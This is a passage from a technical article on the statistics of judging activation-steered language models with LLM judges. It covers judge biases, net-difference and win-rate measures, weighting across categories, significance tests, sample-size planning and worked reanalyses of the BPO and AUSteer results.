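(θ + δx) + (c − δ)x = θ + cx

The same verdicts therefore fit a high-quality answer judged with little bias and a lower-quality answer judged with more bias equally well. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help tell these cases apart. The usual correction separates them only by assuming that quality and elaboration are unrelated. In tests, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

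Evaluators can isolate the effect of presentation by having a judge model compare terse and elaborated versions of the same content. For a steering test, an editor could rewrite some base answers to match the steered answers' length without adding facts. A judge that prefers the rewritten versions to the originals is probably rewarding length.

### When steering itself changes length

Length control can remove a bias or part of a real effect, depending on what the evaluator wants to know. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted way for a model to influence the judge. This makes sense if steering toward honesty happens to add 200 words of padding, but much less sense if the steering is meant to shorten answers, as in Vitenko's experiments, because users would receive the short answers and not hypothetical ones of equal length.

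Longer answers can also win by being more informative. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) divides the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, and argues that length affects verdicts through information mass. Its remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. This isolates content quality at a given length but removes credit for useful extra detail.

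Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judge models gave longer answers higher scores, but this association effectively disappeared once the researchers accounted for the human scores. People apparently valued length in much the same way as the judges. The longer answers may have been better, or people and judges may share a bias toward length, and the regression can't separate these two explanations.

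The raw win rate therefore better estimates the judge's preference between the answers users would see, while the length-controlled rate estimates how much of that preference would remain if the answers were equally long. An evaluator should report both rates, along with the average length of each model's answers. If the rates differ greatly, people can read a sample of the longer answers to check whether the extra text is useful.

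### Better prompts and judge panels

A better prompt can make a judge model agree with humans more often without making it less biased. Soumik compared nine strategies on five judges, including swapping the answers, adding a scoring rubric and asking for step-by-step reasoning. Combining these three raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5 to 71.0 percent. Both gains remained significant after a correction for testing 20 combinations. But Claude's preference for markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

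Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered that preference to 0.49, which is still large. No strategy reduced length bias in every judge. The combined strategy also cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the adversarial LLMBar pairs from 66.5 to 53.5 percent, although it helped on MT-Bench. Removing markdown from both answers before judging is a more direct remedy, if the user didn't ask for formatting.

Using judges from several model families can reduce preferences that differ between families. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings toward the group's consensus. On a separate set of 100 prompts, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, and the range of self-preference narrowed from between −21 and +56 percent to between −15 and +4 percent. The self-preference range would narrow to some extent even if the ratings were no more accurate,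 because the method moves each judge's ratings toward the others' and self-preference is measured as the distance between them. The higher correlation with human rankings is better evidence that the ratings improved.

A panel can't correct a bias that most of its members share, and a majority vote may make the bias worse. If three judges each independently choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, at least two of them will choose it on 64.8 percent of prompts. The false difference then grows from +20 points with one judge to about +30 with the majority vote. Averaging the three judges' net differences would leave it at +20.

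### Correcting the estimate with human labels

People can judge a random sample of the same pairs, and the evaluator can use the disagreements to correct the judge's result. If J is the judge's verdict and H the human verdict, both scored +1, 0 or −1 as before, then

corrected d = average J on all prompts + average (H − J) on the labelled prompts

Suppose a judge model's win-minus-loss difference is +20 points on 1,000 prompts, and people also label 100 of those prompts. On those 100, the judge's labels give 61 wins and 39 losses, a difference of +22 points, while the human labels give 56 wins and 44 losses, a difference of +12. The judge's difference is 10 points higher than the human one, so subtracting 10 from the original +20 gives a corrected result of +10.

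The correction has its own sampling error. If the judge and the people disagreed on 19 of the 100 pairs, the correction's standard error would be about 9 points, nearly as large as the corrected effect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend stratified prediction-powered inference, a version of this method that estimates the correction separately for groups in which the judge's bias is likely to differ. In a steering test, those groups could be the task categories, since a judge may reward cheerful wording in a letter but not in a proof.

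Xu and colleagues use trusted labels to decide whether to apply a bias correction, which would need far fewer labels than estimating a precise one. With at least ten labelled examples, their check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 simulated decisions, although they put the upper limit on its error rate at 6 percent.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard. In the data from Spiliopoulou and colleagues, all three raters gave the same score 81 percent of the time, but agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28 out of 1. People can also prefer long or confident answers for the wrong reasons, and adjusting a judge model to match their verdicts would preserve that bias.

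## Turning wins, ties and losses into a net difference

Papers usually reduce the shares of wins, ties and losses to one number, such as the net difference, d = w − l, which some papers write as ΔWR. It ranges from −100 points, when the steered model loses every comparison, to +100 points, when it wins every one, and is zero when wins and losses are equal.

The half-tie win rate counts each tie as half a win, and the decisive win rate leaves ties out:

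half-tie win rate = w + t/2 = (1 + d)/2

decisive win rate = w/(w + l)

The three shares sum to 1, so replacing t with 1 − w − l turns w + t/2 into (1 + d)/2. The half-tie win rate and the net difference therefore contain the same information on different scales. Converting between the net difference and the decisive win rate also requires the tie rate:

d = (1 − t) × (2 × decisive win rate − 1)

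A reader who knows both d and t can recover the original shares:

w = (1 − t + d)/2

l = (1 − t − d)/2

For example, if the net difference is +20 points and 40 percent of comparisons are ties, the steered model won 40 percent of all comparisons and lost 20 percent.

Papers use "win rate" for several of these quantities. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) scores a tie as half a win. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side. If two equally good models tie on 40 percent of prompts, each has a win rate of 50 percent by the first method and 30 percent by the second. The choice makes little difference in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, where only 4 of 168 pairs tied on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other. It matters much more in steering tests, which often have many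 ties.

### Equal net differences with different ties

The same net difference can come from very different results. All three steered models in this table have a net difference of +20 points.

| Wins | Ties | Losses | Net difference (points) | Half-tie win rate | Decisive win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0% | +20 | 60% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | +20 | 60% | 66.7% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | +20 | 60% | 60% |

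The first model improved one answer in five and made none worse. The last made two in five worse, which a developer would probably want to know before releasing it. These are the two extremes for a net difference of +20, which allows any tie rate from zero to 80 percent.

The decisive win rate has the opposite weakness because it leaves out ties. A steered model with 60 percent wins and 40 percent losses has a decisive win rate of 60 percent, and so does one with 6 percent wins, 90 percent ties and 4 percent losses. The second hardly differs from its base model, and its net difference of +2 points reflects this. Publishing the shares of wins, ties and losses avoids both problems and takes only a sentence.

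### What +20 points means

A net difference of +20 points means a half-tie win rate of 60 percent, which is 10 points, not 20, above the 50 percent expected from equal models. A half-tie win rate of 70 percent corresponds to a net difference of +40. The net difference changes by twice as much as the win rate because turning a loss into a win adds one win and removes one loss. If two models each win 50 of 100 comparisons and 10 verdicts then switch to the steered model, it leads by 60 to 40, a net difference of +20 points.

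A net difference of +20 also doesn't mean that accuracy rose by 20 points. The net difference would equal the change in accuracy if the judge declared a win when only the steered answer was correct, a loss when only the base answer was correct, and a tie otherwise. Judges that also reward style or miss errors don't meet that condition.

Calling +20 a 20 percent improvement in the answers would also be wrong, because the verdicts don't record the margin of each win. A half-tie win rate of 60 percent is 20 percent higher than the 50 percent of an even contest, and the same relation holds for any net difference d, since dividing (1 + d)/2 by one half gives 1 + d. So "20 percent" is correct as a description of how often the model won compared with an even contest, but few readers will take it that way without an explanation.

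### The case for the net difference

Despite its faults, the net difference is a sensible summary. Anyone can calculate it from the counts without fitting a statistical model. It is also symmetric, so swapping the steered and base models turns +20 into −20, and equal models score zero whatever the tie rate. A win rate that gives ties to neither side lacks this symmetry. A win rate of 30 percent could mean that the two models are equal, with 40 percent ties, or that the steered model lost 70 percent of the time.

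The net difference is calculated over all comparisons, including ties, while the decisive win rate excludes them. If a steered model wins 2 comparisons, loses none and ties 98, its decisive win rate is 100 percent, but its net difference is only +2 points.

Medical researchers have the same choice of measures when they compare patients in pairs. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) matches each treated patient with a similar patient in the control group and compares their outcomes, much as a steering test compares two answers to one prompt. The win rate minus the loss rate is called the net benefit in this field, or the win difference. *Sample size determination for win statistics in cluster-randomized trials* (2025) defines it alongside two ratios:

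win ratio = w/l

win odds = (w + t/2)/(l + t/2) = (1 + d)/(1 − d)

The win ratio ignores ties, and the win odds split them evenly between wins and losses. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* shows how much the two can differ. In the TRILUMINATE trial, pairwise comparisons gave 11,348 wins for the treatment, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. The win ratio was 1.48 and the win odds 1.28, and the same counts give a net difference of about +12 percentage points. The article calls the higher ratio an overestimate of the effect. That criticism is fair if readers take the ratio to describe all patients, but 1.48 is correct for the pairs whose outcomes differed.

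Ties can also make a net difference look small. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* describes a trial in which 75.6 percent of comparisons were ties, because most patients in both groups survived without going to hospital for heart failure. The win difference was 1.9 points. This implies about 13.2 percent wins and 11.3 percent losses, or a decisive win rate of roughly 54 percent. The review recommends reporting the win difference and the win ratio together, which would also suit steering tests.

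How much ties should count depends on what they mean. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines three sets of comparisons in which people judged two models' answers against each other. In each set, 30 to 40 percent of the votes were ties. In a sample of 3,000 comparisons from the largest set, a tie was 37 percent more likely when the question was very easy and 35 percent more likely when it was highly objective. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference. A tie may therefore reflect an easy question more than similarity between the models.

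The net difference depends on how many easy prompts the evaluator includes. Suppose a steered model has 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses on 100 prompts, a net difference of +20 points. The evaluator then adds 100 prompts so easy that every comparison is a tie. The net difference falls to +10 points, although the steered model has not changed and its decisive win rate is still 62.5 percent.

### The Black-Box Prompt Optimization study

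*Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a net difference, ΔWR, as an increase in win rate. Its method, BPO, trains a small language model to rewrite users' prompts so that other models will answer them better. BPO changes the prompt and not the model's activations, so it is not a steering method. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later steering paper, uses the same measure to compare steered answers with the original ones.

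For each test prompt, the same model answered the original wording and the rewritten wording. GPT-4 then saw the two answers in shuffled order and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers used four test sets: Vicuna Eval with 80 prompts, Self-Instruct Eval with 252, Dolly Eval with 200, and BPO-test Eval with 200 prompts from the same sources as the training data.

For gpt-3.5-turbo, the answers to rewritten prompts won 54.1 percent of the time and lost 32.2 percent, averaged over the four sets. The difference, ΔWR, is 22.0 points when calculated before rounding. Both percentages come from the same contest, and the "original" win rate being subtracted is the loss rate of the new answers. The paper's abstract calls the difference "a 22% increase in the win rate", which, like the delta in ΔWR, wrongly suggests a change from an earlier value.

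Several other descriptions of the same result would be equally accurate:

- The half-tie win rate was 61.0 percent, 11 points above an even contest.
- The decisive win rate was 62.7 percent.
- The rewritten prompts won 68 percent more comparisons than they lost.

The half-tie win rate is also 22 percent higher than 50 percent, so the abstract's wording is true under that reading. But the paper doesn't explain it that way. It calls a 60 to 40 result a "20% win rate increase" and a 70 to 30 result a 40 percent increase. A reader who takes the first to mean a rise of 20 percentage points will think the effect is twice as large as it is.

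The researchers also used a second judge, Claude v1.3, whose published results contain no ties. For gpt-3.5-turbo, it recorded 59.7 percent wins and 40.4 percent losses, a net difference of +19.3 points. The wins-only rate was 5.6 points higher than with GPT-4, while the net difference was 2.7 points lower. We would expect this if Claude had divided GPT-4's ties fairly evenly between wins and losses, since an even split doesn't affect the net difference, but the two judges also differ in other ways.

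### Averaging over test sets

The published ΔWR gives each of the four test sets equal weight, regardless of size. The general formula for a combined net difference is

combined d = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

where each d is the net difference on one set and the weights a sum to 1. With equal weights, each set counts for 25 percent. Weighting by prompts makes Vicuna Eval count for 80/732, or 10.9 percent, and Self-Instruct Eval for 252/732, or 34.4 percent. With equal weights, then, a single Vicuna prompt has about three times as much influence as a Self-Instruct prompt.

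The table shows GPT-4's verdicts for five models. The last column recalculates the average with every prompt counted equally.

| Model | Vicuna (80) | Self-Instruct (252) | Dolly (200) | BPO-test (200) | Sets weighted equally | Weighted by prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | +28.7 | +13.1 | +26.0 | +20.0 | +22.0 | +20.2 |
| gpt-4 | +6.3 | +2.0 | +28.0 | +4.0 | +10.1 | +10.1 |
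| claude-instant-1.2 | +37.6 | +9.1 | +4.5 | +0.5 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| claude-2 | +20.0 | +10.3 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +8.8 | +7.1 |
| text-bison | +40.0 | +15.9 | +14.5 | +11.5 | +20.5 | +16.9 |

For claude-instant-1.2, weighting by prompts reduces the average difference by a third, because most of the equally weighted average came from the 80 Vicuna prompts. For gpt-4, the two averages agree, but neither describes the results well, because the rewritten prompts led by 28 points on Dolly Eval and by only 2.0 to 6.3 points on the other three sets. Without Dolly Eval, the equally weighted average would be +4.1. The pattern was the same with the second judge, at +24.0 on Dolly Eval and +2.4 to +7.6 elsewhere, so it isn't specific to GPT-4 as a judge.

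Equal weights make sense if the sets represent equally important uses, and weighting by number of prompts makes sense if the prompts together resemble what users ask. The sizes of these four sets probably reflect convenience more than what users ask, so it is best to read the separate results first.

### Comparing two methods through the base model

Evaluators often test several steering methods against the same base model and rank them by net difference. Feng and colleagues, for instance, report their method's advantage over rivals as a difference between ΔWRs. Subtracting in this way can badly misstate how two methods would compare directly, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

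Suppose a careful reader marks the answers to 100 prompts out of 10 and always prefers the higher mark.

| Prompts | Base model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Method A beats the base model on 70 prompts and loses on 30, a net difference of +40 points. Method B wins on 60 and loses on 40, for +20. A's net difference is 20 points higher, but in a direct comparison B beats A on 90 of the 100 prompts and loses on 10, for +80. This can happen because the results against the base model don't show how much each method won or lost by, or whether the two did well on the same prompts.

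A common way around this is to assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single strength and derives every win rate from the gap between two strengths. With ties counted as half wins, the predicted direct result is

d(A against B) = (d_A − d_B)/(1 − d_A × d_B)

where d_A and d_B are the results against the base model. If these are +60 and +20 points, the formula gives +45, not +40. For small differences, it is close to plain subtraction. It can't rescue the example above, where no single strength describes how either method behaves.

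Real comparisons also depart from the model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 language models with one another on AlpacaEval's instructions. GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 50 percent against GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. Under the model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, a net difference of +36 points, but it won 72 percent, a net difference of +44. The paper also ranked the language models by their results against each of the 20, and only a fifth of them kept the same rank in every list.

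The rankings never formed a cycle, in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. On individual prompts, however, the stronger of the two judges gave inconsistent preferences 4.0 to 8.5 percent of the time. The rate was highest for three models of similar quality, which is closer to the usual steering comparison between versions of one model.

The BPO study allows a direct check. Cheng and colleagues compared BPO with PPO and DPO, two methods of training a model on preferences, using the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna. They tested each method against the original model and against one another.

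| Comparison | Result by subtraction | Direct result |
|---|---|---|
| BPO against PPO | +13.1 − 8.7 = +4.4 | +7.9 |
| BPO against DPO | +13.1 − 18.1 = −5.0 | +0.9 |
| BPO with PPO against PPO alone | +17.0 − 8.7 = +8.3 | +12.3 |
| BPO with DPO against DPO alone | +32.9 − 18.1 = +14.8 | +11.2 |

The two columns differ by 3.5 to 5.9 points. Chance could account for gaps of that size, but they are large enough to change the order of BPO and DPO. The paper concludes that BPO outperforms both rivals, but against DPO that conclusion also depends on how the test sets are weighted. BPO led by 10.1 points on Vicuna Eval and 2.0 on BPO-test Eval, and trailed by 3.6 on Self-Instruct Eval and 5.0 on Dolly Eval. The overall difference is +0.9 if every test set counts equally and −1.0 if every prompt does, so the fairest reading is that the two methods were about level.

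The choice of common opponent also matters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked models using each of 22 opponents in turn and found that the strongest and weakest opponents gave the poorest rankings. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't help rank the rest. The researchers advise comparing models directly when there are three or fewer. This advice applies to the simplest steering comparison, where two methods and a base model require only three sets of comparisons.

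### A worked example with five categories

Suppose an evaluator tests a steered model on 40 prompts in each of five categories. On red-teaming prompts, the judge picks the safer answer, and on the others it picks the more useful one.

| Category | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net difference (points) | Half-tie win rate | Decisive win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 | 26 | 8 | −5 | 47.5% | 42.9% |
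| Coding | 8 | 22 | 10 | −5 | 47.5% | 44.4% |
| Commonsense | 9 | 24 | 7 | +5 | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Writing | 25 | 5 | 10 | +37.5 | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| Red-teaming | 12 | 10 | 18 | −15 | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| All 200 prompts | 60 | 87 | 53 | +3.5 | 51.8% | 53.1% |

The steered model does much better at writing, worse at refusing harmful requests, and about the same on everything else. The pooled result is (60 − 53)/200, or +3.5 points, which could be mistaken for a slight improvement across the board. The results of −5 and +5 each come from a margin of two prompts, too few to rule out chance. Without the writing prompts, the steered model has 35 wins and 43 losses on 160 prompts, and the pooled result becomes −5 points.

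Another steered model could reach the same +3.5 with one or two more wins than losses in every category. Developers would have good reason to treat the two models differently, because only the first needs a safety review before anyone uses it to write letters.

Weighting the categories by expected use changes the result again. The next table uses the same verdicts with different weights.

| Intended use | Mathematics | Coding | Commonsense | Writing | Red-teaming | Net difference (points) |
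|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | +3.5 |
| Writing assistant | 5% | 5% | 20% | 60% | 10% | +21.5 |
| Technical assistant | 40% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 5% | −2.4 |
| Safety review | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 60% | −1.5 |

If the other four categories share the remaining weight equally, the combined result is positive when writing gets more than about 12 percent of the weight. The number of prompts in each category can have the same effect, even if no one chooses the weights. With 80 writing prompts and the same win and loss rates, the pooled result would have been +9.2 points.

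The decisive win rate is harder to combine across categories. The simple average of the five categories' rates is 51.0 percent, but the pooled rate for all 200 prompts is 53.1 percent, because pooling gives more weight to categories with fewer ties. Writing and mathematics each have 40 prompts, but writing accounts for 35 of the 113 decisive verdicts and mathematics for only 14.

If the judge had looked for the more helpful answer, and every red-teaming win or loss had come from one model refusing and the other complying, the red-teaming wins and losses would have swapped. The pooled result would then have risen from +3.5 to +9.5 points, entirely because of harmful requests that the steered model no longer refused. Even with the safety instruction, a better letter can cancel out a failed refusal in the pooled result, so it is safer to leave red-teaming out of the average and report it separately.

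The evaluator should choose the weights for the remaining categories before seeing the verdicts. An evaluator who chose the weights for all five categories afterwards could report any figure from −15 to +37.5 points.

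## How much a small prompt set can show

Forty writing prompts are a small sample of everything people ask a model to write. Another forty would give a somewhat different net difference, even with the same steering and a perfect judge. The standard error estimates how much the result would vary between such sets. It doesn't include judge bias, which adding prompts would not remove.

### The standard error of a net difference

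With wins scored +1, ties 0 and losses −1, as before, the average score over n prompts is the net difference, d. Squaring the scores turns wins and losses alike into 1, so the average squared score is w + l. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, or w + l − d². Averaging over n independent prompts divides the variance by n:

standard error = √((w + l − d²)/n)

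With enough prompts, the interval d ± 1.96 standard errors contains the true net difference in about 95 percent of repeated tests. In the five-category example, the writing verdicts were 25 wins, 5 ties and 10 losses, which gives

√((0.625 + 0.25 − 0.141)/40) = 0.136

The 95 percent interval is therefore +37.5 ± 27 points. The last column of the table gives the result of a sign test, explained below.

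| Category | Wins, ties, losses | Net difference (points) | 95% interval | Sign test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6, 26, 8 | −5 ± 18 | −23 to +13 | 0.79 |
| Coding | 8, 22, 10 | −5 ± 21 | −26 to +16 | 0.81 |
| Commonsense | 9, 24, 7 | +5 ± 20 | −15 to +25 | 0.80 |
| Writing | 25, 5, 10 | +37.5 ± 27 | +11 to +64 | 0.017 |
| Red-teaming | 12, 10, 18 | −15 ± 26 | −41 to +11 | 0.36 |
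| All 200 prompts | 60, 87, 53 | +3.5 ± 10 | −7 to +14 | 0.57 |

Only the writing interval excludes zero. The red-teaming result is compatible with both no change in safety and a 41-point loss, so it isn't evidence that the steered model is safe.

For a weighted average of categories, the standard error is

combined standard error = √(a₁²SE₁² + a₂²SE₂² + … + aₖ²SEₖ²)

where the a's are the weights. The writing-assistant weights, which give writing 60 percent, turn the pooled +3.5 ± 10 into +21.5 ± 17. The margin grows because most of the result now depends on 40 prompts.

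### Why wins and losses are not independent

A tempting shortcut is to treat the win rate and the loss rate as two independent percentages and add their variances, w(1 − w) and l(1 − l). The correct variance is larger:

w + l − d² = w(1 − w) + l(1 − l) + 2wl

The formula includes the extra 2wl because the steered model can't win and lose on the same prompt. A set of prompts that happens to produce more wins will therefore tend to produce fewer losses, and both changes move the net difference in the same direction. For the writing prompts, the shortcut gives a margin of ±20 points instead of ±27. When there are no ties, it makes every interval about 29 percent too narrow.

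Accuracy scores usually have the opposite problem. Treating two models' scores as independent makes the interval too wide, because the models tend to miss the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, as Vitenko did, and calculating the standard error of those differences. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance. A head-to-head verdict already compares the models on one prompt, so the formula above matches Miller's except that Miller divides by n − 1 when estimating the variance. That change would widen the writing margin from 26.6 to 26.9 points.

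### The sign test and the five categories

The sign test asks how often chance alone would produce such an uneven split if wins and losses were equally likely. It ignores ties, which favour neither model. For the 35 writing prompts with a winner, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(35, 25) + C(35, 26) + … + C(35, 35)]/2³⁵ = 0.017

where C(35, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 35 prompts are wins.

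The writing result's p-value of 0.017 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evaluator tested five categories. If steering had no effect on any of them, and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance below 5 percent by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.01, so the writing result is no longer significant.

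The writing result narrowly misses the corrected threshold. If one of the ten losses had been a win, the split would have been 26 to 9 and the p-value 0.006. The result is decent evidence that steering helped with writing, but an evaluator should confirm it on new prompts. The correction would be unnecessary if the evaluator had named writing as the one category of interest before seeing any verdicts, because only one test would then matter.

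### How many prompts are enough

To plan a test, an evaluator chooses the smallest effect worth detecting and how often the test should detect it. The second choice is the power, usually 80 percent. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to verdicts with a 5 percent threshold, becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (w + l − d²)/d²

Suppose the true net difference is +10 points and 20 percent of verdicts are ties. Then w is 0.45, l is 0.35 and the variance is 0.79, so the test needs about 620 prompts. The next table gives the approximate number for other cases.

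| True net difference (points) | 20% ties | 60% ties |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| +10 | 620 | 310 |
| +20 | 150 | 70 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. More ties reduce the number needed, but only if the difference between the win and loss rates stays the same. Adding easy prompts that always end in a tie wouldn't help, because that would shrink the difference too.

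To detect a difference of +10 points in each of five categories at the stricter 0.01 threshold, the evaluator would need about 920 prompts per category, or 4,600 in all. Even at the ordinary threshold, the test would detect a true +10 only about 11 percent of the time with 40 prompts and about 36 percent with 200. A nonsignificant result with either number of prompts is therefore weak evidence that steering did nothing.

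Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 40 prompts and 20 percent ties, a positive result must reach about +26 points before its confidence interval excludes zero. If the true effect is +10 points, any significant gain will be more than two and a half times the true effect.

### When the normal approximation fails

The ±1.96 rule assumes that the average score follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for a few hundred prompts but can fail with 40. In the writing category, d is 2.77 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.006 under the bell curve. This is below the 0.01 threshold, while the p-value from the exact sign test was above it. When the two methods disagree on a small prompt set, the exact test is the safer choice.

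The approximation fails completely if every verdict is the same. Suppose a judge declares a tie on all 40 red-teaming prompts. The formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of 0 to 0, as if the two models were certain to be equally safe. But a steered model that loses on 7 percent of such prompts would have about a 5 percent chance of losing none of the 40.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with a known true accuracy and checked how often each kind of interval contained it. At 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time, and intervals from smaller sets did worse. The three recommend Bayesian intervals, or the Wilson interval for a single percentage. Miller is more willing to use the bell curve, but mostly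 discusses tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, where the methods give similar answers.

One of the Bayesian methods in Bowyer and colleagues' paper adapts easily to wins, ties and losses. It starts by treating every combination of the three rates as equally likely, then updates on the counts:

(w, t, l) ~ Dirichlet(1 + wins, 1 + ties, 1 + losses)

The Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about shares that sum to 1. The evaluator draws several thousand sets of rates from it, calculates w − l for each, and takes the middle 95 percent as the range. For the writing prompts, the range is roughly +8 to +59 points, centred on +35. It lies closer to zero than the ordinary interval because the starting assumption is equivalent to adding one win, one tie and one loss to the data. With 40 ties, the method would give a range around zero instead of a single point.

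Another common method is the bootstrap, the repeated redrawing of questions that Vitenko used. It is useful for complicated statistics, such as a length-controlled win rate, that have no simple formula for the standard error. But it doesn't fix the problem of a small sample. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small sets. If all 40 questions in a set are ties, for example, every resample is all ties too, and the interval has zero width.

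### Ten verdicts on one prompt

Suppose a judge compares the same two birthday poems ten times and picks the steered model's poem every time. A sign test on 10 wins and no losses gives a p-value of 0.002, but all ten comparisons use one prompt, so they show only that the judge is consistent about these two poems. The steered model might still lose on a wedding speech or a letter of complaint.

A verdict can vary because the evaluator chose different prompts, because the models sampled different answers, or because the judge gave a different reply to the same pair. If the evaluator generates K pairs of answers for each of n prompts and asks for J verdicts on each pair, the variance of the net difference is

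variance = (V_prompts + V_answers/K + V_judge/(K × J))/n

Each V is the variance from one source. Only a larger n reduces all three terms. Suppose V_prompts is 0.4 and the other two are 0.2 each. The next table compares a single pass over 40 prompts with several ways to use 400 judge calls.

| Design | Judge calls | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts, one pair each, judged once | 40 | ±28 |
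| 40 prompts, one pair each, judged ten times | 400 | ±24 |
| 40 prompts, ten pairs each, judged once | 400 | ±21 |
| 400 prompts, one pair each, judged once | 400 | ±9 |

An evaluator who used n = 400 in the standard error formula for 400 verdicts on 40 prompts would report a margin of about ±9 points, but the true margin is more than twice as large. Miller warns against the same mistake with repeated answers to exam questions. The correct method is to average the verdicts on each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the 40 averages.

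Sampling several answers to each prompt is still worthwhile when new prompts are hard to find. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, sampling answers usually added more variation than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models had to differ by 8 points for a significant result with one answer per problem, but by only 2 to 4 points after averaging many answers. Wang expects averaging to help more when the models are closely related, as a steered model and its base model usually are. These results come from automatic scoring, so they may not hold for a judge's preferences.

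Repeating judge calls probably helps less than adding prompts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same answers ten times at temperature zero, and about 5 percent of its verdicts flipped between runs. The flips mostly cancelled out, and none of the ten models it judged switched between winning and losing overall. But four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the rankings were too small to distinguish from chance. The paper attributes this to the limited number of prompts, which would still be a problem with a perfectly consistent judge.

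Consistent verdicts across repeated calls can also hide other variation. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates the effects of the judge prompt's wording, the order of the answers and repeated calls. Lowering the temperature made the verdicts of a Qwen judge more consistent from call to call, but the estimated effect of rewording the prompt became nearly five times as large.

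The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined safety ratings of four models' answers to 36 prompts. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and judges' disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7 percent. A test with one judge can't measure either source of variance, so its interval applies only to that judge.

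### Related prompts

Prompts can also resemble one another so closely that each new one adds little information. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on problems made from templates, each of which produces many versions of one question with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of the model's score between draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10.

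The design effect estimates how much such similarity increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts from each source, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 40 writing prompts came from eight templates with five versions each, and ρ was 0.3. The design effect would be 2.2, so the 40 prompts would give about as much information as 18 independent ones. The margin would grow from ±27 to ±39 points, and the interval would then include zero.

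Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the mathematics templates but typically only 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software project. For red-teaming sets, ρ may be closer to the higher figure, because evaluators often put many requests into the same few jailbreak templates. For example, Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 prompts combine 25 jailbreak texts with 100 requests, so they contain much less information than 2,500 unrelated prompts would.

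### AUSteer's published results

The steering method AUSteer, by Feng and colleagues, changes at most 100 individual numbers in a model's activations, while competing methods change whole blocks of them. It picks the numbers that most consistently rise or fall between bad and good example answers, then scales each one up or down. The researchers tested two versions, one for the model's attention components and one for its feed-forward components, which process each token separately.

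On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the feed-forward version had a ΔWR of 22.0 points against the unsteered model, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. SADI, an earlier steering method, had 13.5. The paper's appendix lists 200 test prompts, but the main results table gives no tie counts or intervals. If there were no ties, 22.0 points would mean 122 wins and 78 losses, and the margin would be

1.96 × √((1 − 0.22²)/200) = 0.135

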